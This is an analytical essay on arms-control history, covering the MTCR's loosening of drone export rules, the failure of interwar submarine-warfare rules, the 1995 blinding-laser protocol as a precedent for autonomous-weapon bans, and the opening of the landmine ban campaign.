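The United States proposed looser rules for drones but did not get the required consent of every MTCR member. On 24 July 2020 it unilaterally began treating Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour as Category II. Kimball notes in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that arms manufacturers had lobbied for years to export large drones more quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed more flexibility for exports of some Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to partners with strong export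 controls, though not for exports of complete factories.

The second Trump administration went further that September. American officials now review drone sales much as they review fighter aircraft sales, so the presumption of denial no longer applies. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) named the United Arab Emirates and countries in eastern Europe among the likely buyers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quoted an American official as saying the policy would keep the United States from "ceding that space to Turkey and China".

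The regime's rules still put large drones in Category I, but in 2026 its most powerful member does not read them as written. This is hard to call a violation, because the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government, but it shows how easily a founding member can loosen a supplier regime without leaving it. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that even these changes are insufficient, because missiles and drones have become "widely available weapons of choice" and the presumption against spreading them needs rethinking.

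China, by contrast, announced tighter export controls on 19 October 2026 for drones above certain technical thresholds and for their critical components, software and technology (DIGITIMES, *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies*, 2026). Beijing cited its non-proliferation commitments and eased procedures for some products now common in civilian use (Chen, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, 2026). The controls took effect on 18 November and cover parts that Russia uses in its Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones. Ukraine welcomed them (The Moscow Times, *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia*, 2026). It is too early to know whether fewer parts are reaching Russian factories.

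Iran, long one of the regime's main targets, has become a leading exporter of military drones. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures that attribute 86 percent of the world's military drone exports over the past few years to the United States and Iran. A Shahed carries a warhead of roughly 50 kg, a tenth of the Category I threshold. Cheaper drones are even less like the weapons the regime's founders had in mind. The trade site DroneXL (2026) points out that a $500 commercial drone can destroy a $5 million tank, and that the advantage comes from manufacturing volume and fast software updates, which limits on payload and range do not restrict.

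### Cartels and the value of delay

Critics have called the regime a cartel from early on. Scharre and Lamberth use the term "security cartels" for arrangements in which states restrict sales of weapons they keep themselves. They contrast the missile regime with the Australia Group, whose members have given up the chemical and biological weapons they try to deny to others. Members of the missile regime have not given up missiles, and the United States even supplies Britain with Trident missiles, which carry nuclear warheads thousands of kilometres. According to a 2002 article from the Arms Control Association, export controls without a shared norm look "much like a cartel" to a developing country.

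The criticism is largely accurate, and it matters in practice because the regime needs the help of countries such as China. A country that regards the rules as unfair has less reason to enforce them on its own companies. Members are more willing to comply because each wants to keep its military lead, but this motive stops working once outsiders sell the same product, as American drone policy shows.

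Defenders reply that an unequal rule can still make the world safer by slowing the spread of missiles. Karp argues that delays gave neighbouring countries time to adjust, so one country's advances no longer threatened to upset a whole region. Scharre and Lamberth likewise see slower diffusion as the best such regimes can achieve. The length of the delay depends heavily on how hard it is for an outsider to make the weapon or assemble it from commercial parts. Large rocket engines are difficult to make, which helped the controls work against the Condor II, whereas small drones use motors and electronics sold in hobby shops.

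The delay caused by export controls also shrinks over time. Better electronics and manufacturing make old technologies such as ballistic missiles cheaper to copy, and a country that has built up its own industry needs fewer imports. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin argues that Iran reached this stage years ago, and that foreign parts now speed up its programme but no longer determine whether it succeeds. Other analysts disagree, citing allegations in American diplomatic cables that Chinese-made graphite vanes, used to steer a rocket's exhaust, were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010.

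The value of a delay depends on what changes in the meantime. Argentina's military government started the Condor II missile program, and an elected president who wanted something else from the United States cancelled it. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, thirty years after the Missile Technology Control Regime began. Export controls may account for some of that time, but the same family ruled the country throughout and still wanted the missile.

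## Rules for submarine warfare between the world wars

Between the world wars, governments wrote rules that restricted how submarines could be used but not who could acquire them, the reverse of missile export controls. A navy could use submarines freely against enemy warships, but a captain had to meet certain conditions before sinking a merchant ship. Germany, Britain and the United States all accepted these rules, and all three had abandoned them by the end of 1941.

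### Conditions from an older law

The interwar rules for submarines came from prize law, the custom that governed attacks on trade at sea. A warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship first. It could seize contraband, meaning goods that helped the enemy's war effort, and sometimes the ship too, as a "prize". In some circumstances it could sink the ship instead, but only after bringing the crew to safety, because the law treated merchant sailors as noncombatants. A cruiser could do this because it had room for prisoners and a freighter posed little threat to it.

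In the First World War, according to Scharre and Lamberth, German submarines at first mostly followed the custom. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. It assured the United States that these ships would never fire first, but secretly instructed their captains to open fire on any submarine obviously pursuing them. In February 1915 Germany responded to the British blockade by announcing that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. That May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people. After American protests, Germany restrained its submarines for some periods, but it lifted its restrictions in early 1917 and the United States entered the war.

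At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. Britain depended on imported food and had a great surface fleet, so it had more to lose from submarines than anyone. France and others refused, arguing that the fault lay in how Germany had used them. The delegates then drafted a treaty that required a submarine to leave a merchant ship alone if it could not capture the ship within the rules. Another article prohibited the use of submarines against trade entirely, on the grounds that they could not attack it lawfully in practice. The treaty would have allowed courts to punish offenders as if for piracy, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it.

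The London Naval Treaty of 1930 kept the conditions but dropped the general prohibition and the penalties. Article 22 (reprinted on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu) held submarines to the same rules as surface ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the people in them would be safe in the existing sea and weather, with land close by or another vessel able to take them aboard.

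The London Protocol of 1936 repeated the article word for word, with no expiry date. It has 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936). Germany joined within weeks. Many other states gave up nothing by joining. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia, none of which had a coast.

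A submarine that complied with the rules gave up its main advantage, concealment. To order a ship to stop and inspect its papers, the submarine had to surface, where it was slow and fragile. A freighter could ram it, and one shell hole might keep it from diving again. During the search, the freighter's radio operator could report the submarine's position to warships and aircraft. Lifeboats in mid-ocean did not count as a place of safety, so the captain had to take the crew aboard before sinking the ship, but a typical German submarine already held more than forty men in very little space. If he couldn't take them, he had to let the ship go.

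### From the Athenia to Pearl Harbor

Germany began the Second World War with orders to obey the rule, because Hitler hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner Athenia northwest of Ireland, and 112 people died. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) recounts that Hitler and the head of the navy at first refused to believe a German submarine had done it. The submarine's captain, Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. Britain called the sinking deliberate and introduced defensive measures, some of which also strained the Protocol. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked their superiors for looser rules.

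Britain again armed its merchant ships. According to *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*, an article on the French military site Theatrum Belli, it had planned this before the war, and its 1938 handbook told merchant captains to report submarines. Within weeks of the war's start, Germany allowed its submarines to attack without warning any merchant ship that used its radio when stopped, or that sailed without lights near Britain. Scharre and Lamberth think it would be unfair to describe these as attacks on civilians, since a ship that reported a submarine was in effect scouting for the Royal Navy.

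Other steps are harder to defend. On 22 September a German staff officer suggested that the navy silently approve the sinking of darkened ships in waters that only the British used, as long as captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, later testified that the navy never issued such an order, though one of his biographers says this was official policy. By October Germany was largely ignoring the rule when attacking British shipping. Around the end of the year Dönitz told his captains, "Do not rescue any men; do not take them along" (Robert H. Jackson Center's *Direct Examination of Doenitz*). He added that weather and distance from land made no difference, although the Protocol had made both decisive.

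Britain kept to the rule until the spring of 1940. On 8 May the Admiralty announced that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

The United States disregarded the rule from the start of its war with Japan. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American navy ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". In 1917 the United States had gone to war largely over the same practice. According to Theatrum Belli, the navy and its lawyers recognised that unrestricted warfare would violate the Protocol and prepared justifications, including necessity and reprisal. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost in the war.

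### Dönitz at Nuremberg

In 1946 the Allied tribunal at Nuremberg judged Dönitz, who had risen to command the German navy. One charge was that he had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the Protocol. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific. According to Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, Kranzbühler wanted to show that the American navy had read the rule as the German navy had. On that reading, a government could declare a zone of operations and warn all ships to stay out, and its submarines would not have to warn each ship inside the zone separately. Nimitz replied that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific.

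The judges did not convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships, because Britain had drawn those ships into its naval operations. They did find that sinking neutral ships without warning inside the German zones breached the Protocol, since governments had known about such zones from the earlier war and had made no exception for them. They also found that he had ordered his crews not to rescue survivors. The defence argued that a submarine's safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. "This may be so," the judges answered, in the text reprinted by the French history site PHDN, but a commander who could not rescue should let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope".

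The Nuremberg judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, in view of the Skagerrak order and Nimitz's answers. His ten years in prison were for other crimes. The rule survived as law, but the tribunal set no punishment for breaking it. Dönitz's lawyer, Kranzbühler, had pointed out that the naval powers dropped the criminal penalties of 1922 from their 1930 treaty. In the transcript published by Harvard Law School, he inferred that they had concluded criminal law could not solve the problems of naval warfare.

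### Why the rule failed

Scharre and Lamberth argue that submarines could not follow the rule in practice, and some captains who tried had poor results. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen about 2,000 yards away. Its captain considered himself "bound by international law", so he surfaced and ordered the liner to stop. A German aircraft then chased the submarine off. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the British troopship Laconia, found Italian prisoners of war among the survivors, and radioed for help. An American bomber attacked the submarine while it had survivors aboard and lifeboats in tow. Dönitz then forbade all such rescues.

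But the judges' remark about the periscope shows that this explanation is incomplete. A captain could always comply by letting the ship go. The rule was impossible to follow only for a navy that insisted on using submarines to attack merchant ships, so the main thing to explain is why navies insisted on it.

One explanation for why states broke the rule is that submarines were too valuable to restrain. Britain and Japan were islands that depended on imports, and submarines could reach those imports where surface ships could not. This explains the American decision well, because the attack on Pearl Harbor had crippled the navy's battleships and left submarines among the few forces able to strike Japan's shipping. It explains Germany's decision less well, because in September 1939 Germany had 26 ocean-going submarines and could normally keep only about a third of them on patrol, while Dönitz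 thought he needed 300. Breaking the rule that autumn could not win the war and risked provoking the United States.

Fear of retaliation was also weak. The Royal Navy's surface ships had cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas early in the war, so British submarines had few merchant ships left to sink in reply.

Legro instead argues that the armed forces' own habits of thought determined when restraint broke down. He compares submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of gas, all of which governments had condemned between the wars. Britain and Germany considered all three militarily significant, and both wanted restraint when the Second World War began. Since the war and the opponents were the same in every case, differences in what was at stake cannot explain why some limits held longer than others.

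He then looks at what happened when a limit came under strain by accident, and tests four theories against the record:

- **Friction.** The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz stressed chance and confusion in battle, which should produce violations on either side.
- **The security dilemma.** A state should escalate if waiting would leave it exposed to a first blow.
- **Standard organisation theory.** Armed forces should escalate with any weapon that they have routines for using.
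- **Organisational culture.** A service should escalate with methods that fit its beliefs about the right way to fight, and overlook provocations involving methods it dislikes.

Legro uses evidence such as doctrine, plans, exercises and internal correspondence to establish what each service believed. German submariners had trained to attack merchant shipping, and on the eve of war they needed instructions explaining the legal procedure for stopping a ship. The Royal Navy relied on battleships and regarded the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. In its first submarine accident of the war, a British submarine sank another, the Oxley.

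The roles were reversed in the air, where Britain's air force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland and Germany's mainly supported its army. When British bombers struck the German city of Mönchengladbach in May 1940, possibly without authority, Germany did not retaliate, and Hitler reportedly blamed the early raids on somebody losing his head. The stray German raid on London that August involved only a dozen aircraft and did light damage, yet Britain sent about 100 bombers against Berlin. Churchill had already asked in July about being ready to bomb the city by 1 September. The accident ended restraint partly because Britain was prepared to treat it as a reason to escalate. Neither side's forces much liked gas, and it was not used on the battlefield.

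Legro's best evidence is this reversal, because a theory that simply called one country more aggressive would fail to explain either the submarines or the bombers. Single incidents are weaker evidence. The loss of the Oxley, for example, may have been due to confusion. A critic could also argue that culture just reflected strategy, since Germany faced an island that depended on trade. Legro replies that until the late 1930s the Royal Navy's main expected enemy was Japan, also an island. Britain lacked the battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific but never seriously considered a cheaper submarine blockade.

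His argument has more trouble explaining the American case, which lies outside his comparison of Britain and Germany. By his own account, the United States had also neglected the submarine, yet it discarded the rule within hours. Culture can explain why Germany broke the rule before Britain did, but the value of cutting off an island's trade better explains why the others followed. His book, *Cooperation under Fire*, extends the comparison from accidents to the wider pattern of restraint and escalation.

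### Conditions that combatants must judge

Early rules on bombing from the air failed in a similar way. In 1923 negotiators at The Hague drafted rules that allowed attacks only on military targets and forbade them where bombs would fall indiscriminately on civilians. Near the front, a sufficiently important target could justify the danger to civilians. No government formally adopted these rules. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city had defences, and Poland had little means of retaliating. After the German raid on Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain extended its bombing to oil plants, railways and factories inside Germany. These were nominally military targets, but the bombers were so inaccurate that they hit the surrounding cities.

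Both sets of rules permitted a weapon under conditions that someone had to judge during combat. A submarine captain had to decide through a periscope whether a ship was neutral, armed or resisting. The enemy could change some of these facts, for example by bolting a gun to a ship's deck. Almost any violation could pass for an honest mistake, as the staff officer assumed when making the suggestion about log entries. An outright ban on gas left much less to judge. Scharre and Lamberth add that governments could keep gas in depots under central control, whereas the commanders of submarines and bombers had to use their own discretion. Rules that require human control over autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty if they depended on judgements made in combat.

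Outright bans have held up better in war than conditional ones, perhaps less because of their form than because governments attach conditions to weapons they want to keep. The submarine is an example, since Britain sought a complete ban in 1922 and could not get one. The 1922 prohibition on attacking trade would have been a simpler rule than the one governments adopted. It might still have failed once Britain armed its merchant ships, because each submarine captain would again have had to decide whether a ship was a merchant ship or a warship.

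Clear orders were not enough to ensure that submarine captains obeyed the London rules. British and German captains both began the Second World War with instructions to follow them, and Dönitz repeated the German instructions by radio on the day that Lemp, a U-boat captain, sank the passenger liner Athenia.

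## The ban on blinding laser weapons

In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons. The ban depends mainly on what a weapon was designed to do, so an army can judge whether a weapon is allowed long before a battle, whereas the London submarine rules left the hardest judgements to captains during combat. No state is known to have broken the ban. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite it as a model because governments adopted it before any army had fielded blinding lasers in large numbers.

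### Lasers aimed at eyes

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances to targets and guide bombs, but a strong enough beam can also destroy eyesight. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light (wavelengths of about 400 to 1,400 nanometres) onto a tiny spot on the retina. This makes the beam roughly 100,000 times more intense, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The focused beam burns the retina or ruptures its blood vessels, and doctors had no effective treatment. Goggles help only if their makers know the laser's wavelength in advance.

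By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons that could blind by 1995. It sent two prototypes, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War, but troops did not use them. The most advanced project was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted onto an M16 rifle and could burn out a retina 3,000 feet away. The Army said the system targeted enemy optical equipment. Human Rights Watch replied that the beam would leave a pair of binoculars intact and blind the person looking through them.

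The Chinese arms company Norinco was more open about its laser's purpose. In spring 1995 it exhibited the 33 kg ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised it in a leaflet as able to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Norinco put the range for direct eye injury at two to three kilometres.

### The American reversal

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973 and tried again, with Switzerland, at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments at the time still thought such weapons were science fiction. After the conference, the ICRC held four meetings of experts on how the lasers worked and what sudden blindness does to people. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Human Rights Watch answered that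 a blinded soldier would probably be shot next. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons, gave the campaign an opportunity. The treaty's members were preparing a conference on landmines, and Sweden insisted on leaving room for another subject. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

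The American position changed within nine months. Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Defense Secretary, William Perry, in July. Norinco's sales leaflet had meanwhile made it easier to imagine American soldiers as victims. On 31 August the Army awarded a contract for the first of about 2,500 LCMS rifles it planned to buy. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

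*Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) describes an emotional debate inside the Pentagon in the summer of 1995. Jan Lodal, a senior official, said afterwards that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The Pentagon announced the end of the LCMS programme on 12 October, a day before the conference in Vienna adopted Protocol IV.

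### The text, clause by clause

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", Britain preferred "primarily", and the Americans thought it covered any weapon with blinding among its functions. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American reading into the text, so the ban covers weapons designed to blind as their "sole combat function" or as "one of their combat functions". This avoided the "sole object" loophole of the 1899 gas declaration.

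Article 1 protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The United States wanted this phrase so it could keep lasers for use against optical systems. Read literally, the article does not cover a weapon designed to blind only people looking through binoculars or gunsights.

States also may not transfer the banned weapons to anyone. Austria pushed for this rule because a member might otherwise supply a country outside the protocol. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. A member may therefore still develop, build and store blinding lasers.

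Article 2 covers all military lasers, including range-finders. It requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against causing permanent blindness, such as training their soldiers. An earlier draft would have forbidden anyone to blind people with a laser beam as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who blinded someone by accident could face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the potential victims mattered more than the potential war criminals. The final wording puts the duty on the state, though Doswald-Beck argues that the article still rules out ordering troops to blind people with a range-finder.

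Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Campaigners called this a loophole, but Doswald-Beck reads the exemption more narrowly. She argues that a beam fired at someone holding binoculars does nothing to the binoculars, so the injury can hardly be incidental.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200. Someone with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what most people see at 200 feet. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale is better suited to measuring the blurred vision caused by cataracts than the damage from laser burns, which destroy parts of the retina. Several delegations insisted on a number anyway, and one added that its weapons designers needed it.

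Armed forces gave up little under these terms. They kept laser range-finders, bomb guidance, lasers that disable sensors, and dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's sight. However, a laser that dazzles at long range can blind at close range. The protocol also does not cover lasers that burn people to death.

The protocol has no inspectors and does not oblige members to consult one another about suspected violations. Austria proposed a duty to consult, but the negotiators ran out of time. Inspection would have been difficult anyway. Human Rights Watch conceded that some range-finders differ little from laser weapons in their technical specifications, and that the real distinction is their function and intended use. Battlefield lasers are also common across modern armies, which would put them in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. The protocol is consistent with what Vaynman and Volpe advise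 for such technologies, since it mostly restricts behaviour instead of capability.

### The record since 1998

The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 111 parties in March 2025, including the United States, China and Russia. Iran, North Korea and Syria are not parties to the convention itself. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no state had used the banned weapon in armed conflict, and no confirmed case has become public since.

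States have nevertheless aimed lasers at each other's crews many times. In 2018 the United States accused China of injuring two American airmen's eyes near Djibouti, which China denied. Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023) reports that the Philippines accused China of temporarily blinding a crew in the South China Sea. In November 2025 the crew of the Russian ship Yantar directed lasers at British pilots tracking it near Scotland, according to the Royal Navy (2025). The Aviationist's *Russian Spy Ship Yantar Points Laser at RAF P-8 Poseidon* (2025) notes that the type of laser is unknown and that Russia and China routinely aim lasers at surveillance aircraft to drive them away.

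None of these incidents clearly broke the protocol. Nobody has shown that the lasers were designed to blind permanently, and the rules on use apply in armed conflict, though Austria had wanted them to apply in peacetime too. The incidents show how much hostile laser use the protocol's narrow definition does not cover. Reports of worse injuries need checking. VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) debunked a Facebook claim that a Chinese naval laser had blinded a Filipino soldier.

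Lasers that shoot down drones are a newer test of the ban. *Rise of drone warfare sharpens focus on laser defense* (Urbain, 2026) explains that they could do this far more cheaply than missiles. In August 2026 the American military used one to destroy three drug-cartel drones over southern Texas, according to *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026). Laser Wars' *How to Counter a Laser Weapon* describes Chinese systems that can destroy drones up to 25 km away, and a growing export market.

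These weapons are legal under the protocol because they are designed to burn machines. The Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* expects no problem of unnecessary suffering when armies use them against drones, missiles, rockets or mortars. But many of them emit near-infrared light at around 1,000 nanometres, which the eye focuses on the retina, and their beams are far stronger than a range-finder's, so a stray reflection could blind a pilot or a bystander. Article 3 would excuse such blinding as incidental if the army had taken the precautions in Article 2.

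Misidentification is also a practical danger. *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the American military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed nearby airspace. In April the FAA concluded that the laser system did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft", according to *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

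The spread of anti-drone lasers has not broken the ban so far, but it makes the ban depend more on how soldiers behave. In 1995 an army that wanted to blind people had to buy a special weapon, and cancelling the purchase removed most of the temptation. An army with high-energy lasers on its trucks can already blind people, and only orders and training keep the crews from aiming the lasers at anyone.

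### Restraint or lack of interest

The ban may have succeeded because armies did not much want the weapon. Human Rights Watch itself concluded from interviews with people in the American programmes that the weapon's military value was very limited. A gunner could not easily tell whether the beam had hit, or by how much it had missed. Long-range guided weapons already did most of what the lasers were meant to do in a tank battle. After two decades of research, the US Army admitted in July 1995 that it had no specific tactics for using the lasers.

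But the Army was about to buy thousands of laser rifles, which low interest does not explain. The Marine Corps also wanted a laser weapon and ranked it fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. Scharre and Lamberth judge that blinding lasers had undoubted military value and were within many countries' reach, and they attribute part of the ban's success to its narrowness.

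The best evidence of real restraint is the Pentagon's cancellation of the LCMS. The protocol does not ban production, and the Army's lawyers had argued in 1994 that even a ban on blinding weapons would not affect the LCMS, because its main targets were optical devices. Doswald-Beck reports indications that Norinco withdrew the ZM-87 from sale. This is weaker evidence, because the protocol forbids exporting such a weapon, although that rule did not come into force until 1998.

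The treaty may deserve less credit than the campaign for it, because Perry changed American policy before the Vienna conference opened. His generals had little enthusiasm for the weapon, so public disapproval could outweigh the case for buying it. The same pressure would probably have achieved much less against a weapon they considered essential. The ICRC's experts gave rich countries another reason to agree by arguing that cheap blinding lasers would spread, so any advantage would last 20 or 30 years at most.

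### A precedent for autonomous weapons

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic urged members of the same convention, who were already discussing autonomous weapons, to ban them preemptively, as they had banned blinding lasers in 1995. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* finds similar concerns in both cases: offence to public conscience, danger to civilians, rapid spread, doubts about existing law, and the need to protect legitimate technology.

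Crootof (2015) answered in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the two weapons have little in common. She combined her own list of traits with Watts's into twelve conditions that favour a ban. She did not assess lasers against every condition, so some entries in the middle column are based on the negotiating record instead.

| Condition favouring a ban | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons, according to Crootof |
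|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Useful, but not uniquely so | Uniquely effective where humans could not survive or react in time |
| Other means can do the job | Dazzlers often can | Not for some tasks |
| It is familiar | Effects well understood | No other weapon acts so independently |
| Earlier rules exist | General rule against unnecessary suffering | No related regulation |
| It would disrupt little | Little disruption expected | Significant potential for disruption |
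| Forces do not yet rely on it | Mostly prototypes | Already in use |
| It causes needless suffering | Yes | Not necessarily |
| It is indiscriminate | Not inherently | Not necessarily |
| It arouses public concern | Yes | Yes |
| States are committed | Adopted by consensus | Most states developing them uninterested or opposed |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | No agreed definition |
| Violations can be identified | Only in part | Extremely difficult |

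Only public concern clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof recommends regulating them instead, ideally through a new treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

Crootof again does not say how much each of her conditions matters. One of them, that violations can be identified, is hard to meet for lasers too, because the ban depends on what the laser was designed to do. Doctors can at least recognise a retinal burn, as they did in two American soldiers in the Gulf War, though they cannot tell whether a weapon or a range-finder caused it. A missile strike, by contrast, leaves the same damage whether a person or a computer chose the target.

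Human Rights Watch had already acknowledged that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this difference made an early ban more urgent. Crootof replied that the same difference makes states less willing to give up autonomous weapons. The two arguments are compatible, since a ban can be more urgent and also less likely to be accepted by governments.

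They also disagree about whether the weapons already exist. Human Rights Watch wrote that "fully autonomous weapons", which would attack without meaningful human control, were still years away. Crootof counted systems already in service that can select and attack targets on their own. Both may be right by their own definitions, but negotiators would have to choose one definition before writing a ban as clear as the laser protocol.

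The laser ban shows that governments can ban a weapon before it has produced victims. The ICRC called it the first such ban since the one on exploding bullets in 1868, but that overlooks the 1899 declaration against gas, which failed at Ypres. Human Rights Watch also takes the protocol as proof that a ban can spare related technology, since armies went on improving their laser guidance. Related technology was easier to spare with lasers, because an army can use them to measure distances and guide bombs without blinding anyone. With autonomous weapons, campaigners want to ban choosing and attacking a target without a human, which is often the function that armies want.

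## The ban on anti-personnel landmines

Anti-personnel landmines were ordinary military equipment almost everywhere when 122 states signed a treaty banning them in December 1997, whereas governments gave up blinding lasers before any army relied on them. An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when someone steps on it or catches a tripwire. Armies lay them to slow infantry, guard positions and stop enemy engineers from removing larger anti-tank mines.

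The treaty bans a type of weapon, and most states have joined it and destroyed their mines. But between December 2025 and February 2026, five members, all bordering Russia, became the first to leave.

### Rules on how to lay mines

Governments first tried to regulate how armies used mines. Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that later gained the laser protocol, permitted mines but forbade armies to aim them at civilians or lay them indiscriminately. In a town with no ground fighting under way or about to begin, soldiers could lay mines by hand only close to a military objective or with measures to protect civilians, such as fences, signs or sentries. Armies had to record the minefields they had planned in advance, but they only had to try to record the others.

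These rules applied mainly to wars between states, but many of the worst minefields of the 1980s were in countries fighting civil wars, such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique. The protocol also did not require anyone to clear the mines afterwards. A mine that costs a few dollars to make can cost hundreds to find and remove, and can stay live for decades. In the early 1990s aid organisations estimated that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, though this was a rough extrapolation from a few badly affected countries.

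The convention's members tightened the rules in May 1996. The amended protocol covers civil wars and makes whoever lays a minefield responsible for clearing it. Every anti-personnel mine must produce a detector signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron. Soldiers may lay long-lived mines only in areas they mark, fence and guard. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, and at most 10 percent may fail to do so within 30 days. A back-up feature, typically a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 mines may therefore leave 1,000 unexploded after a month and ten still working after four months.

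Campaigners and many governments thought this was far too little. States could postpone the detection and self-destruction requirements for nine years. Poor armies were unlikely to replace cheap mines with expensive ones. An army was also excused from guarding its minefield if the enemy drove it out of the area, which happens often in war. As with the rules for submarines, compliance depended on circumstances the enemy could change. The convention's members decided by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a stricter text.

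### A treaty outside the consensus forum

Six non-governmental organisations, among them Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, had founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The ICRC called for a ban in 1994. By the time the talks on the 1996 rules ended, about 40 governments supported a ban, and Canada invited them to a conference in Ottawa that October. Most delegates expected only to adopt a declaration. But in his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return within 14 months to sign a treaty. He had consulted very few of them beforehand, and several allied governments were annoyed.

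Austria drafted the treaty text, and a core group of mostly small and middle-sized states steered the talks. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a complete ban could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. A two-thirds majority could settle any dispute, so no single state had a veto.

The United States joined the talks late. It asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, a right to withdraw in wartime, and permission to keep the small mines that protect its anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and the Americans gave up the day before the conference adopted the text. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, according to the campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

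Leaving the consensus forum made a strict rule possible, but it also meant going without many of the states whose mines mattered most. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas never joined. Some large producers did join, including Britain, France and Italy, which had been one of the world's main exporters.

### How a common weapon acquired a stigma

Armies had regarded the mine as an unremarkable weapon for half a century, but it fell from favour within about five years. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price, who had earlier studied the taboo on poison gas, argued that campaigners achieved this by changing what governments took their own interests to be. He described four ways they did it.

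The campaign began with reports from surgeons and mine clearers of how many people mines were maiming long after the fighting had stopped. These reports made landmines a humanitarian issue, where they had been a matter of military doctrine. Campaigners then built networks that reached sympathetic officials in many capitals at once. They also tied the new demand to rules that governments already accepted, a technique Price calls grafting. The laws of war forbade indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering, and the ban on gas showed that states could give up a whole class of weapon.

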